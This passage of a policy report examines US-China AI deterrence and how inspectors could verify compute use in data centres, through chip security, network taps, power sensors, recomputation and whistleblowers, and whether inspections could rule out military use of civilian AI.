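Sabotage might only delay a project. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that a state that gives in loses its programme, just as it would in an attack. It may therefore decide to carry on and risk an attack.

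Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to a mistaken attack. But they say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

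Hendrycks and Khoja's reply about vagueness is weaker than it looks, because a power grid failure is easier to notice than an intelligence recursion. The United States does not have to search for an attack that shuts down a grid. An intelligence recursion would take place on a developer's own servers, where it might look like ordinary work from outside. Their argument that states would distrust each other's AI projects even if nobody had proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is stronger. It explains why sabotage is likely, but it does not show that the result would be stable.

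They also argue that a rival which hardens its projects against attack and refuses inspections would confirm its "belligerent intentions". By Jervis's reasoning, a frightened state would also take these steps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if defences against hacking became good enough, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which is much more likely than hacking to start a war.

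MIRI would set the limit earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which a state can observe far more easily than an intelligence recursion. But an early limit would also block a lot of useful, harmless AI.

Others want to reduce the stakes, so that waiting is less dangerous for a state. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less disastrous. In the hedging example, if resilience reduced the loss from 100 to 40, the state would hedge only when its suspicion passed 25%. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

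### What Washington and Beijing say about each other

American officials have linked China's AI to its armed forces for years. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, it said China was using such technology to modernise its military and commit human rights abuses. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military and intelligence services, though he did not name China in that passage. Later in 2025 officials accused DeepSeek and Alibaba of helping the Chinese military, without publishing their evidence.

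Chinese officials tend to see the security argument as an excuse for holding China back. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, and OpenAI and Google agreed to work with Anthropic to limit its pace. Amodei described China as an authoritarian state that could misuse AI, but he also urged Washington to seek international limits with Beijing. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by accusing the heads of American AI companies of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation, according to the Russian-language news site The Insider, citing the Washington Post.

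The state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal part of a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that the companies wanted to write the rules themselves, slow China down and keep the American lead. China's minister of state security complained more broadly, in a journal published under the country's internet regulator, that some countries talk of protecting national security while denying others access to advanced technology. He accused both the Biden and Trump administrations of restricting China's AI through export controls. His article appeared on the same weekend as Amodei's proposal, so he may well have written it before the proposal came out.

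The minister also said China had responded to the controls by developing its own processors. The export controls fit Jervis's description well. Washington restricted chips to keep them from the Chinese military. Beijing took this as an attempt to contain China and built up its own chip industry, and American agencies now know less about the chips China has. China has also become suspicious of the chips it can still buy. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market.

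Official statements are not always sincere expressions of fear. A Chinese official who calls a slowdown a trick may also be trying to get export controls lifted, and an American official who warns about China may want money for American AI. Trump also rejected a slowdown, on the same Monday as the Chinese foreign ministry's statement.

Amodei's proposal gave Beijing little reason to change its mind, because a company can announce a slowdown and secretly carry on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses game theory to examine how a leading state might convince a rival that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. One way is to make a sacrifice at the outset that a state with aggressive plans would be unwilling to make. Another is to "tie its hands" by making a promise it would lose a lot by breaking. A promise to stop a training run would bind an American company in this way only if Beijing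 could find out that the run had continued.

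## What could inspectors and monitoring devices confirm inside a data centre?

Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more than a satellite can. They could count the chips, and with monitoring equipment they could in principle check that the chips had done only what the operator declared. As of late 2026, this equipment exists mostly as designs, laboratory tests and small pilots, so a government could not yet rely on it against a determined rival.

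Baker and colleagues set out a detailed plan for such checks in a RAND working paper, which draws on interviews with 18 experts but has not been peer reviewed. The plan covers only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Checking smaller jobs would require more precise and more intrusive methods.

### Declared and undeclared work

Under the plan, companies declare their large clusters and the work they run on them, including the code, the data and the resulting weights. Inspectors first have to establish whether the chips did the declared work, and then whether that work followed the rules. A company could describe a banned training run as something else, or describe it truthfully and hope nobody notices that it was too large.

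Inspectors also have to rule out undeclared work, but equipment inside a data centre can help only at known sites. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites, their chance of catching that state is about 30%.

Inspectors need an inventory to start from. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility and compares it with what inspectors find. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an equivalent list of chips, processors, memory and networking equipment, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

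Baker and colleagues identify six layers of evidence, three from technology and three from people. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, but they would combine several because the layers fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each caught 60% of violations would together catch about 94%.

### Security features in the chips

The first layer uses the AI chips. With a feature called secure boot, a chip checks a digital signature when it starts and blocks unapproved system software. Approved software could record each job and use a secret key stored in the chip to sign a certificate of, for example, the code and data that produced a particular model. A counter that can only go up would reveal whether the operator had deleted a certificate.

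A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets several parties feed secret data into a program they have all agreed on, while the hardware hides each party's data from the others. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the operator the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the method with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

No other layer gives such a complete record, but an operator that broke the security of its own chips could forge certificates. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

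Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but usually not hardware flaws. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Network taps and power sensors

The next two layers use separate devices, so inspectors do not have to trust the AI chips. A network tap copies data from a cable. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can fit taps to existing data centres, on either the external connection or the internal network. Inspectors then compare the copied traffic with what the declared job should have produced.

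Storing all the traffic would be difficult. A link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, and links between individual chips carry far more. Baker and colleagues therefore propose keeping random samples.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that stores a time-stamped hash of everything entering or leaving the site. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. The operator keeps the data. If inspectors ask about a particular moment, the operator has to produce a declared job whose traffic matches the stored hash.

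Taps on the outer connections miss much of what the chips send one another. Tapping every chip would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced parts of a server. Inspectors cannot read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. Even if they could read all the traffic, nobody yet has a reliable way to use it to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electric current, heat or electromagnetic emissions. The readings can show that a chip was busy, and their pattern gives some idea of the type of work. Because they can't show which model the chip was running, inspectors also have to rerun some of the declared work. For precise readings, each chip may need its own sensor, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

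### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

The other three layers rely on the large number of people needed to build a frontier model. OpenAI credited 287 of its people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. A state that cheats on a large scale has to stop many of the people involved from talking or from finding out.

An engineer may see too little of a project to realise that it breaks an agreement. In the whistleblower programme Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would show employees the relevant parts of the company's declaration and ask whether they were true. The company would have to send staff regularly to an office that the inspectors control, and everyone would stay for the same length of time so that a whistleblower did not stand out. Rewards might also help, and the US securities regulator reported awarding $600 million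 to whistleblowers in 2023.

Inspectors can interview staff, who may not want to reveal anything, and look for contradictions between their answers. Staff could defeat this by rehearsing their answers. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence may reveal hidden projects and false declarations, though other countries can't easily check its findings. It may also become harder to gather as companies protect their model weights better, because the same security keeps out foreign agencies looking for violations.

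These three layers could start soonest because they need little new technology, but it is uncertain how well they would work. A government might give the forbidden work to a small, loyal group and watch its members closely. Chinese and American secrecy laws could also make it a crime to talk to foreign inspectors unless the agreement made an exception. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

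### A check by recomputation

Recomputation means running part of the declared work again to see whether it gives the declared result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one such design. Suppose inspectors want to check the company from earlier, which trained a model on 50,000 chips for ninety days.

1. **The company commits to a record.** It divides the run into one-minute segments, 129,600 in all. For each segment it saves the weights at the start and end, the code and the data. It immediately gives the inspectors a hash of each record, which reveals nothing useful about the weights but prevents the company from altering the record later.
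2. **The inspectors choose.** After the run they pick segments at random. The company could not have known in advance which ones to prepare.
3. **A trusted cluster reruns the segments.** The inspectors check each record against its hash, load the starting weights, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the declared final weights.
4. **The inspectors account for the rest of the chips' time.** They use power readings to look for work that is missing from the records.

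Both sides have to trust the cluster in step 3. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply, secure and operate the chips, while the company's side controls the building and everything that leaves it. The cluster's output could be as short as "pass" or "fail". The low-trust design separates the fast chips that rerun the work from very simple devices that calculate hashes, compare results and limit what information gets out, so the two sides have to examine only the simple devices closely.

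The number of checks depends on how much of the record might be false. If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% are false, 60 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
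|---|---|---|
| 5% (4.5 days of the run) | 95% | 59 |
| 1% (22 hours) | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% (2 hours) | 6% | 2,995 |

The total number of records hardly affects how long the check takes, so the method suits very large runs. Longer segments make the check slower. Rerunning 60 one-minute segments on a trusted cluster of 500 chips would take about 100 hours, if those chips worked as efficiently as the company's. Rerunning 60 one-hour segments would take 250 days. But with shorter segments, the company has to save its weights more often, which takes a lot of storage.

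The calculation assumes that every false record fails its rerun. If half of them passed, 60 checks would find a problem only 78% of the time.

Honest records can also fail a check, because chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. If 1% of honest records failed for this reason, 60 checks would produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. *DiFR* (2025) addresses this problem for inference by measuring how far a model's answers differ from a recomputation. It then tests whether harmless rounding could explain the difference, or whether the operator probably used another model, different settings or less precise numbers.

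A company may also try to produce false records that pass inspection. It could join segments from two different runs, so that only the segment containing the join would fail. Checking 60 of 129,600 segments would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues suggest also running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

The company could also write "training" code that copies in weights it calculated elsewhere. To prevent this, inspectors could check that the code has the normal structure of a training program. They could also require random starting weights and a random data order, which makes it hard to plan a fake run in advance. Researchers have tested some of these defences, but nobody has proved that they would stop every attack.

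### Accounting for the chips' time

Rerunning the records can't reveal a job that the company left out of them. For that, inspectors compare the time the chips were running with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

The company's 50,000 chips ran for 2,160 hours, or 108 million chip-hours. The company declares a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would account for all the chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the inspectors think a good team could have reached 50%, the run would have needed only 86 million chip-hours, leaving a fifth of the chips' time unexplained.

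The company may have been less efficient than the inspectors expected, or it may have reached 50%, finished the declared run in 72 days and used the other 18 for something else. In those 18 days the site could do 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times what Wasil and colleagues estimated for the most powerful models of 2024. A modest disagreement about efficiency can therefore hide a large training run.

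Inspectors can learn more from the detailed pattern of power use than from the total, which does not settle the question because how many operations a chip does per unit of energy depends on the work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a whole data centre in the power-meter study described earlier, and Kimpson has since tested the idea on a real chip (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026).

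### Tests of power monitoring

Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data. He built a detector using only examples of permitted work, which was inference and idling, and had it flag anything different. Without any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a simulation of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

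According to Kimpson, two earlier tests in 2026 took the opposite approach and taught detectors to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training with 97% accuracy from electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% using readings from the chips themselves. Against some unfamiliar disguises, detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first study and to 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98% by adding a test that looked for each weight update.

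Kimpson's method is vulnerable while permitted work is being recorded, because he found that an operator could make the detector miss training by secretly doing some during the recording. In one case, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 of permitted work was enough. The detector then missed all the training in one of the three runs that combined it with inference. It still caught more than 99% of training that ran alone, so inspectors who tested it only on that obvious case would have thought it was working.

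The results come from one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept changing the disguise until it worked. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 50,000 chips would produce more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once.

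The test suits a rule that allows inference and bans training. If an agreement allowed some training, a detector would have to tell a declared training run from a secret one. Kimpson did not test this, and the two runs' power patterns might look much the same.

### Two pilots and a forecast

Two small companies are trying to turn these methods into working systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the company is building that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, but it gives no test results. Amodo also hosted the chip in Kimpson's test.

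Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to fit verification equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, whether they ran the declared jobs and which model they loaded. The institute will try to defeat it by faking power readings, forging the chips' signed statements, smuggling data out through permitted traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid Computing won't see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails.

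The project is due to last 18 months, and one of its targets is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, a consistent 10% error would equal the work of 10,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Lucid Computing says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

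Amodo also publishes a progress report on the whole field. According to Lucid Computing's summary, researchers have made significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation, but almost everything needed to deploy them is behind. Recomputation server security, tap installation and physical audits are all "not on track", and nobody has begun attacking recomputation systems to find their weaknesses. Lucid has an interest in pointing out gaps because it sells verification technology, though the gaps are in its own field.

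Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about the longer term. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin School, they say they think states could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One way would be to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where inspectors could run tests without exposing secrets. The table gives some of their judgements.

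| Example of an agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

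The forecast deliberately allows for some difficulties. For example, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. But the forecast also depends on work that governments have hardly begun. Baker and colleagues found one set of grants in 2024 for a leading type of monitoring hardware, worth $4.1 million, or about the price of 140 H100 chips. They expected another $2–10 million for related work in 2025. In July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on such tools.

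### Could the monitoring devices be spies?

A device that monitors a rival's chips could also steal data or sabotage the site. China has raised this fear about ordinary American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

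Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no "kill switches" either, and should not have them, because hackers could exploit any hidden control. That risk is a good reason for Nvidia not to build one, but it can't prove to Beijing that the chips have no hidden controls.

Better proof would require taking chips apart. An engineer can strip a chip layer by layer, scan each one with an electron microscope and compare the result with the official design. This destroys the chip, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues add that the design itself could contain a backdoor, so Nvidia would have to disclose valuable secrets and let outsiders search them for one. The United States would have the same problem trusting a certificate signed by a Huawei chip.

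The American proposals that China objected to are mainly meant to catch smugglers. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented chips relies on customer records instead.

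A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a server at a known place. The reply can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not answer a server there in less than 17 milliseconds. If a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore always took longer than that, officials would have reason to look for it. An operator that extracted the chip's secret key could cheat by putting it in another device in Singapore. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software for this kind of location check, which customers could choose to install.

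A location check does not reveal what a chip is computing or require a way to shut it down. However, a Chinese buyer would have to rely on Nvidia's assurances about what else the software did. American secrecy has made such assurances harder to trust. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch illegal transfers to China.

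To make monitoring devices more trustworthy, Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, watch each other make the devices and keep them off the internet. The host could also take random devices apart to look for hidden parts. This is a good way to find a flaw present in every device, but it would probably miss a few doctored ones. If 5 out of 50,000 sensors contained a hidden transmitter, taking 60 apart would have only a 0.6% chance of finding one. A single transmitter in the right place might be enough to steal secrets, so the host would still need to control every cable and radio signal leaving the building.

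## Could inspections rule out military use of civilian AI?

Even if both governments trusted the monitoring devices, inspections could not rule out military use of civilian AI. Inspectors may one day be able to confirm which model ran in a data centre and what data went into it. But these checks might not reveal military use, because a soldier and a shipping clerk can send requests to the same model on the same chips. A government would also keep inspectors away from the classified computers where its armed forces are most likely to use AI.

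### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined why states have agreed to limit some dual-use technologies, such as long-range missiles, but not others, such as modern drones. They attribute much of the difference to two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship under construction has heavy guns and armour, so a spy in the port can tell it from a cargo ship. But a biological weapons plant can use the same equipment as a vaccine factory. The less distinguishable a technology is, the more closely inspectors have to look to detect cheating.

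Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more sensitive information a close inspection reveals. Nuclear technology has few uses, mostly at isolated sites, so inspectors who tour a reactor learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Armies and businesses both use drones for many jobs, so an inspector in a civilian drone factory might learn how many armed drones the country could build in a war, as well as trade secrets.

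Vaynman and Volpe expect agreement to be least likely when a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. In this "dead zone", each state needs intrusive inspections of its rival but can't safely accept them at home. They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, aiming to cover all those of the modern era. Their table has 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time.

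| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 episodes, including intercontinental missiles since 1970. States agreed limits in both. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States agreed limits in many, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States agreed limits in 3, some with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States agreed limits only on biological weapons, without effective verification. |

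The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their numbers of ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

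In space, by contrast, civilian and military technology became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s American intelligence could distinguish scientific satellites from weapons fairly easily, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. A decade later, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also wreck it. During three unsuccessful rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. Conventional forces had also come to depend on satellites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose too many secrets.

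These histories are better evidence than the counts in the table, because one agreement in five episodes is not clearly different from three in six, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the episodes themselves. States may also have wanted drones and cyber weapons too much to limit them, regardless of what inspectors could see. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics also matters. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

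### Where does AI belong?

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among their 24 technologies because they left out those that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, such as electricity. Their view that AI belongs in the dead zone is therefore a prediction. They expect that any sign of military purpose will be buried in a system's software, and that armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything.

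A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) calls proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed, because states accepted nuclear inspections knowing they would reveal little about their other forces. The chapter also expects AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could convert an ordinary cargo vessel into one.

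*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) looks at each stage of a model's development separately. Hickey thinks algorithms give almost no clue to their purpose and data gives little, while compute offers the best chance of telling military from civilian work. The purpose of a trained model becomes more ambiguous as the model becomes more general. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help army medics decide whom to treat first, and one that answers customers' questions could also analyse intelligence reports.

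*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology. They are as visible as silos but have many more uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, draws on past attempts at arms control and concludes that limits on AI may be possible in some cases.

Whether inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology matters only if a rule treats the two differently. Suppose two states agree that neither may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP for any purpose. Inspectors would have to measure the training run, but not find out who wants the model. However, the limit would also block civilian work. Between the world wars, the great powers faced this choice when factories could switch from making civilian vehicles to making military ones. Banning all mechanised vehicles would have made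 an agreement easier to check, but farmers and hauliers would have had to give up their tractors and lorries.

Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI recognisable. They suggest that a group of leading states and companies, which they call a cartel, could require military systems to use separate hardware, isolated networks or a digital watermark. They cite the separation of missiles from space rockets as a precedent. However, the superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, so a missile left on an open launch pad to pass as a space rocket would have been vulnerable. An army that wanted to hide its use of AI could leave out a watermark with almost no military disadvantage. Isolated networks are a better parallel, because armies already use them to keep spies out. But an isolated network can run a copy of a civilian model, and its existence does not show that the army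 has stopped using commercial services.

### Why states refuse inspections

In principle, inspectors with unlimited access could settle most doubts about a weapons programme. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states don't allow such access because an agreement has to meet two conditions. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that a state would not gain by it. But they must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by attacking or building extra weapons than by keeping the agreement.

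A simplified example shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose a secret military AI programme is worth 60 to a state if nobody finds it and costs the state 40 if somebody does. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × 40 > (1 − chance of detection) × 60,

which means the chance must be above 60%. Suppose that counting chips would catch 10% of such programmes, measuring power and network traffic 40%, and reading every request 90%. Only reading the requests is enough. If this would expose secrets whose loss would cost the state 80, and the agreement is worth only 30 to it, the state will refuse. There would be room for an agreement if inspectors could get the same result while exposing secrets worth less than 30.

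In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections exposed no other secrets. The central problem is therefore that inspections can expose those secrets.

Three periods of arms competition support the argument. Between the world wars, Britain agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. It resisted inspections of its army and air force, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Had France learned this, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

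In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors wanted access to the presidential palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him from American-backed plots. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, reject the common explanation that he was bluffing to deter Iran. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors under an AI agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, but the Iraqi case is a warning that the state may be protecting a different secret.

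When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". It then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories, and the two sides settled for more limited inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

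Coe and Vaynman calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The problem has therefore arisen in very expensive competitions, but the figure does not show how much an agreement would have saved.

The articles also explain the success of SALT differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe think the growing difference between missiles and space rockets mattered independently. If better satellites were decisive, governments that want to verify AI activity should fund research on sensors, but if the difference between missiles and space rockets was decisive, they should separate military AI from civilian AI.

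### How much reassurance does a clean inspection give?

An inspection that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something had there been something to find. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden military AI programme. A good inspection raises an alarm 90% of the time when there is a programme and 5% of the time when there is none. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the estimate to

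0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 3%.

A poor inspection raises an alarm 50% of the time when there is a programme and 40% when there is none. A clean result then lowers the estimate only to

0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 17%.

| Inspection | Estimate before | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (90% and 5%) | 20% | 3% | 82% |
| Poor (50% and 40%) | 20% | 17% | 24% |

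A state that hedges whenever its suspicion is above 10%, like those in the earlier example, would stop hedging after a clean result from the good inspection but not after one from the poor inspection. An alarm from the poor inspection would also be very weak evidence of military use.

How much more often inspectors would raise an alarm over military AI than over civilian AI depends on distinguishability, meaning how easily they can tell the two apart. Encrypted traffic or a defence contractor among the customers would not be a reliable warning sign, because ordinary cloud companies have both. Inspectors could tell the two apart more easily by reading the traffic, but they would also see other secrets. They would see more of them if AI were highly integrated, meaning widely used across the military and the civilian economy.

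Repeating the poor inspection would help if each result were independent, and five clean results would then bring the estimate down to about 9%. But inspectors will miss the hidden programme every time if it is in a building they never enter.

### What could inspectors check?

Baker and colleagues list military limits among the rules that inspectors might one day verify, but they caution that somebody still has to show that a technical rule achieves its political aim. This is particularly hard for a ban on military use, because a company can pass the likely technical checks while serving an army.

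| Check | What a pass would show | How military use could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | The declared model produced the declared answers | Soldiers send requests to the declared model |
| What data trained it | The training run used only the declared data | The army includes its own documents in a request, or trains a copy elsewhere |
| Who uses the site | The accounts match the declared list of customers | A contractor on the list passes the answers to the army |

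The methods from the previous section would help with the first two checks. Rerunning part of the work could confirm that a model gave a particular answer, but not whether the user was military or civilian. To detect military use, an inspector would have to examine the requests or the people sending them.

Even a user's requests can leave their purpose unclear. An officer planning to move 400 tonnes of fuel through a port may type almost the same words as a commercial shipper. A programmer who asks for flaws in software may want to repair it or break into it. Inspectors would often need to know what the user did with the answer, and they would have to find that out at an army headquarters rather than in the data centre.

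Checking customers is more useful when the armed forces do not try to hide that they are the customer. Microsoft's business records showed that the Israeli defence ministry was using its cloud, and an inspector with access to such records could find a similar account. But the PLA buys from hundreds of small firms, many of which also have civilian customers. A customer list that gave only a contractor's name would not show which of its jobs were for the PLA.

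Inspectors could verify some narrower promises. They might confirm that a training run used no undeclared military data, if they could account for the whole run. They could also check a site that accepts no private requests, such as a cluster that runs only climate models and publishes the results. Neither check would stop an army from downloading a model and retraining it on its own computers, as the makers of ChatBIT did.

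Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on exported chips could eventually replace some American bans on selling them, which affect harmless users as well as armies. Such checks might be enough to verify a promise to use the chips only for small jobs, but verifying a promise to keep them from the PLA would require inspectors to tell military users from civilian ones even when both use identical models.

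### Why would states exempt classified clusters?

A log of an intelligence agency's requests would show which people and places it was watching, and perhaps what it had failed to find out. The Pentagon does not let even Anthropic see what it asks Claude, so it would be very unlikely to show its requests to Chinese inspectors. Less detailed records can also be revealing. Daley points out that data on chips and network traffic could show how quickly a state could gather computing power in an emergency and which sites support its security agencies.

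He adds that better AI makes the problem worse for the host. A rival can store harmless-looking records and analyse them years later with a stronger model, or combine them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. The host therefore has reason to release less data, which leaves the rival with more doubt. Politicians who oppose the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more access.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument in 1963, when they were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

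Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites to reduce the risk of exposing secrets. They think states could arrange this within one to two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes going further by gathering chips in declared, monitored sites. Separation would make the civilian sites safer to inspect, but governments would probably still want an exemption for the military ones.

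Even a small exemption would allow a lot of military use. DeepSeek's V3 model needs only 16 H100s to run, so an exempt cluster of 1,000 could run about 60 copies. The exemption would matter much less under a limit on very large training runs, because a cluster of that size would be far too small for such a run.

### Managed access at chemical plants

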